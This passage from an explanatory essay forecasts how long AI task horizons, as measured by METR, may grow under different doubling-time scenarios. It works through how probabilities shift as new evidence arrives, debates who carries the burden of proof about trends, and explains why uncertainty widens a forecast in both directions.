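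Raising the probability of four-month doublings from 20% to 60% triples the median, but it less than doubles the level that the horizon has a 10% chance of exceeding. Even the most sceptical forecaster in the table therefore has reason to take seriously an outcome of nearly 800 hours. Moving ten percentage points from four-month doublings to the speed-up hardly changes the median but doubles that upper level, from 1,200 to 2,400 hours. Two people can agree on the most likely range and still disagree about how much to prepare for extreme outcomes, so a median alone leaves out much of what readers of a forecast need to know.

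The next measurements may not show which path AI is on. In February 2027, the horizon would be 96 hours on both the four-month path and the path that is about to halt, compared with 39 hours on the seven-month path. Say the forecaster had started with probabilities of 40% for the four-month path, 35% for the seven-month path and 25% for the halt, with the same spread around each path. If METR then measured 96 hours that month, the probability of continued four-month doublings would rise to 50%, but the probability of a halt would also rise, to 31%, because that path includes a year of fast growth. By August 2027, the horizon would have reached about 270 hours on the four-month path and stayed at 96 on the halted one.

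Evidence about the causes of progress could distinguish these paths sooner. Falling orders for data centres or slower growth in training compute would make a halt more likely, even while measured horizons were still doubling on schedule. The forecaster also has to say how to measure the result. All the outcomes are far above 16 hours, the point at which METR called its measurements unreliable in May 2026, so checking the forecast will require METR or someone else to time people on much longer tasks.

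### Who has to prove their case

Scott Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who expect AI progress to stop. The retrospective studies partly support this view, since trends predicted dates better than opinion did. Someone who predicts a break in a trend also has to get its timing roughly right, and the forecasters who expected an early end to Moore's law show how hard that is. On this view, a list of possible obstacles isn't enough, because people could have drawn up a similar list at any time during the trend.

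The opposing view is that a past trend doesn't explain its own causes, so anyone who extends it should show that those causes will last, especially if they predict acceleration. They also choose the measure and the starting date, and either choice can make growth look faster.

Anyone who refutes the argument for four-month doublings, or for a plateau, still has to assign probabilities to all the possible outcomes. Much of this dispute comes from instead treating a forecast like a court case, in which one side wins if the other fails to prove its claim. The claims that AI will never reach some level and that its doubling time will keep shrinking for years both need strong evidence, because each rules out so many outcomes.

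Doubt about a trend should usually widen a forecast in both directions. If the growth rate since 2024 is a poor guide to the next two years, the true rate could be higher as well as lower. Suppose the best guess is six doublings, to 768 hours, but the growth rate could be 25% lower or higher. The forecast then ranges from four and a half to seven and a half doublings, or from about 270 to 2,170 hours. This range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, but in hours the upper end is about 1,400 above the best guess and the lower end only about 500 below it. Greater uncertainty about the growth rate can therefore raise the average forecast even though the median stays the same.

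Evidence about a particular cause, by contrast, can shift the whole forecast in one direction. Slower paths become more likely if investors refuse to pay for larger data centres, and faster paths become more likely if AI's contribution to its own research turns out to be growing quickly.
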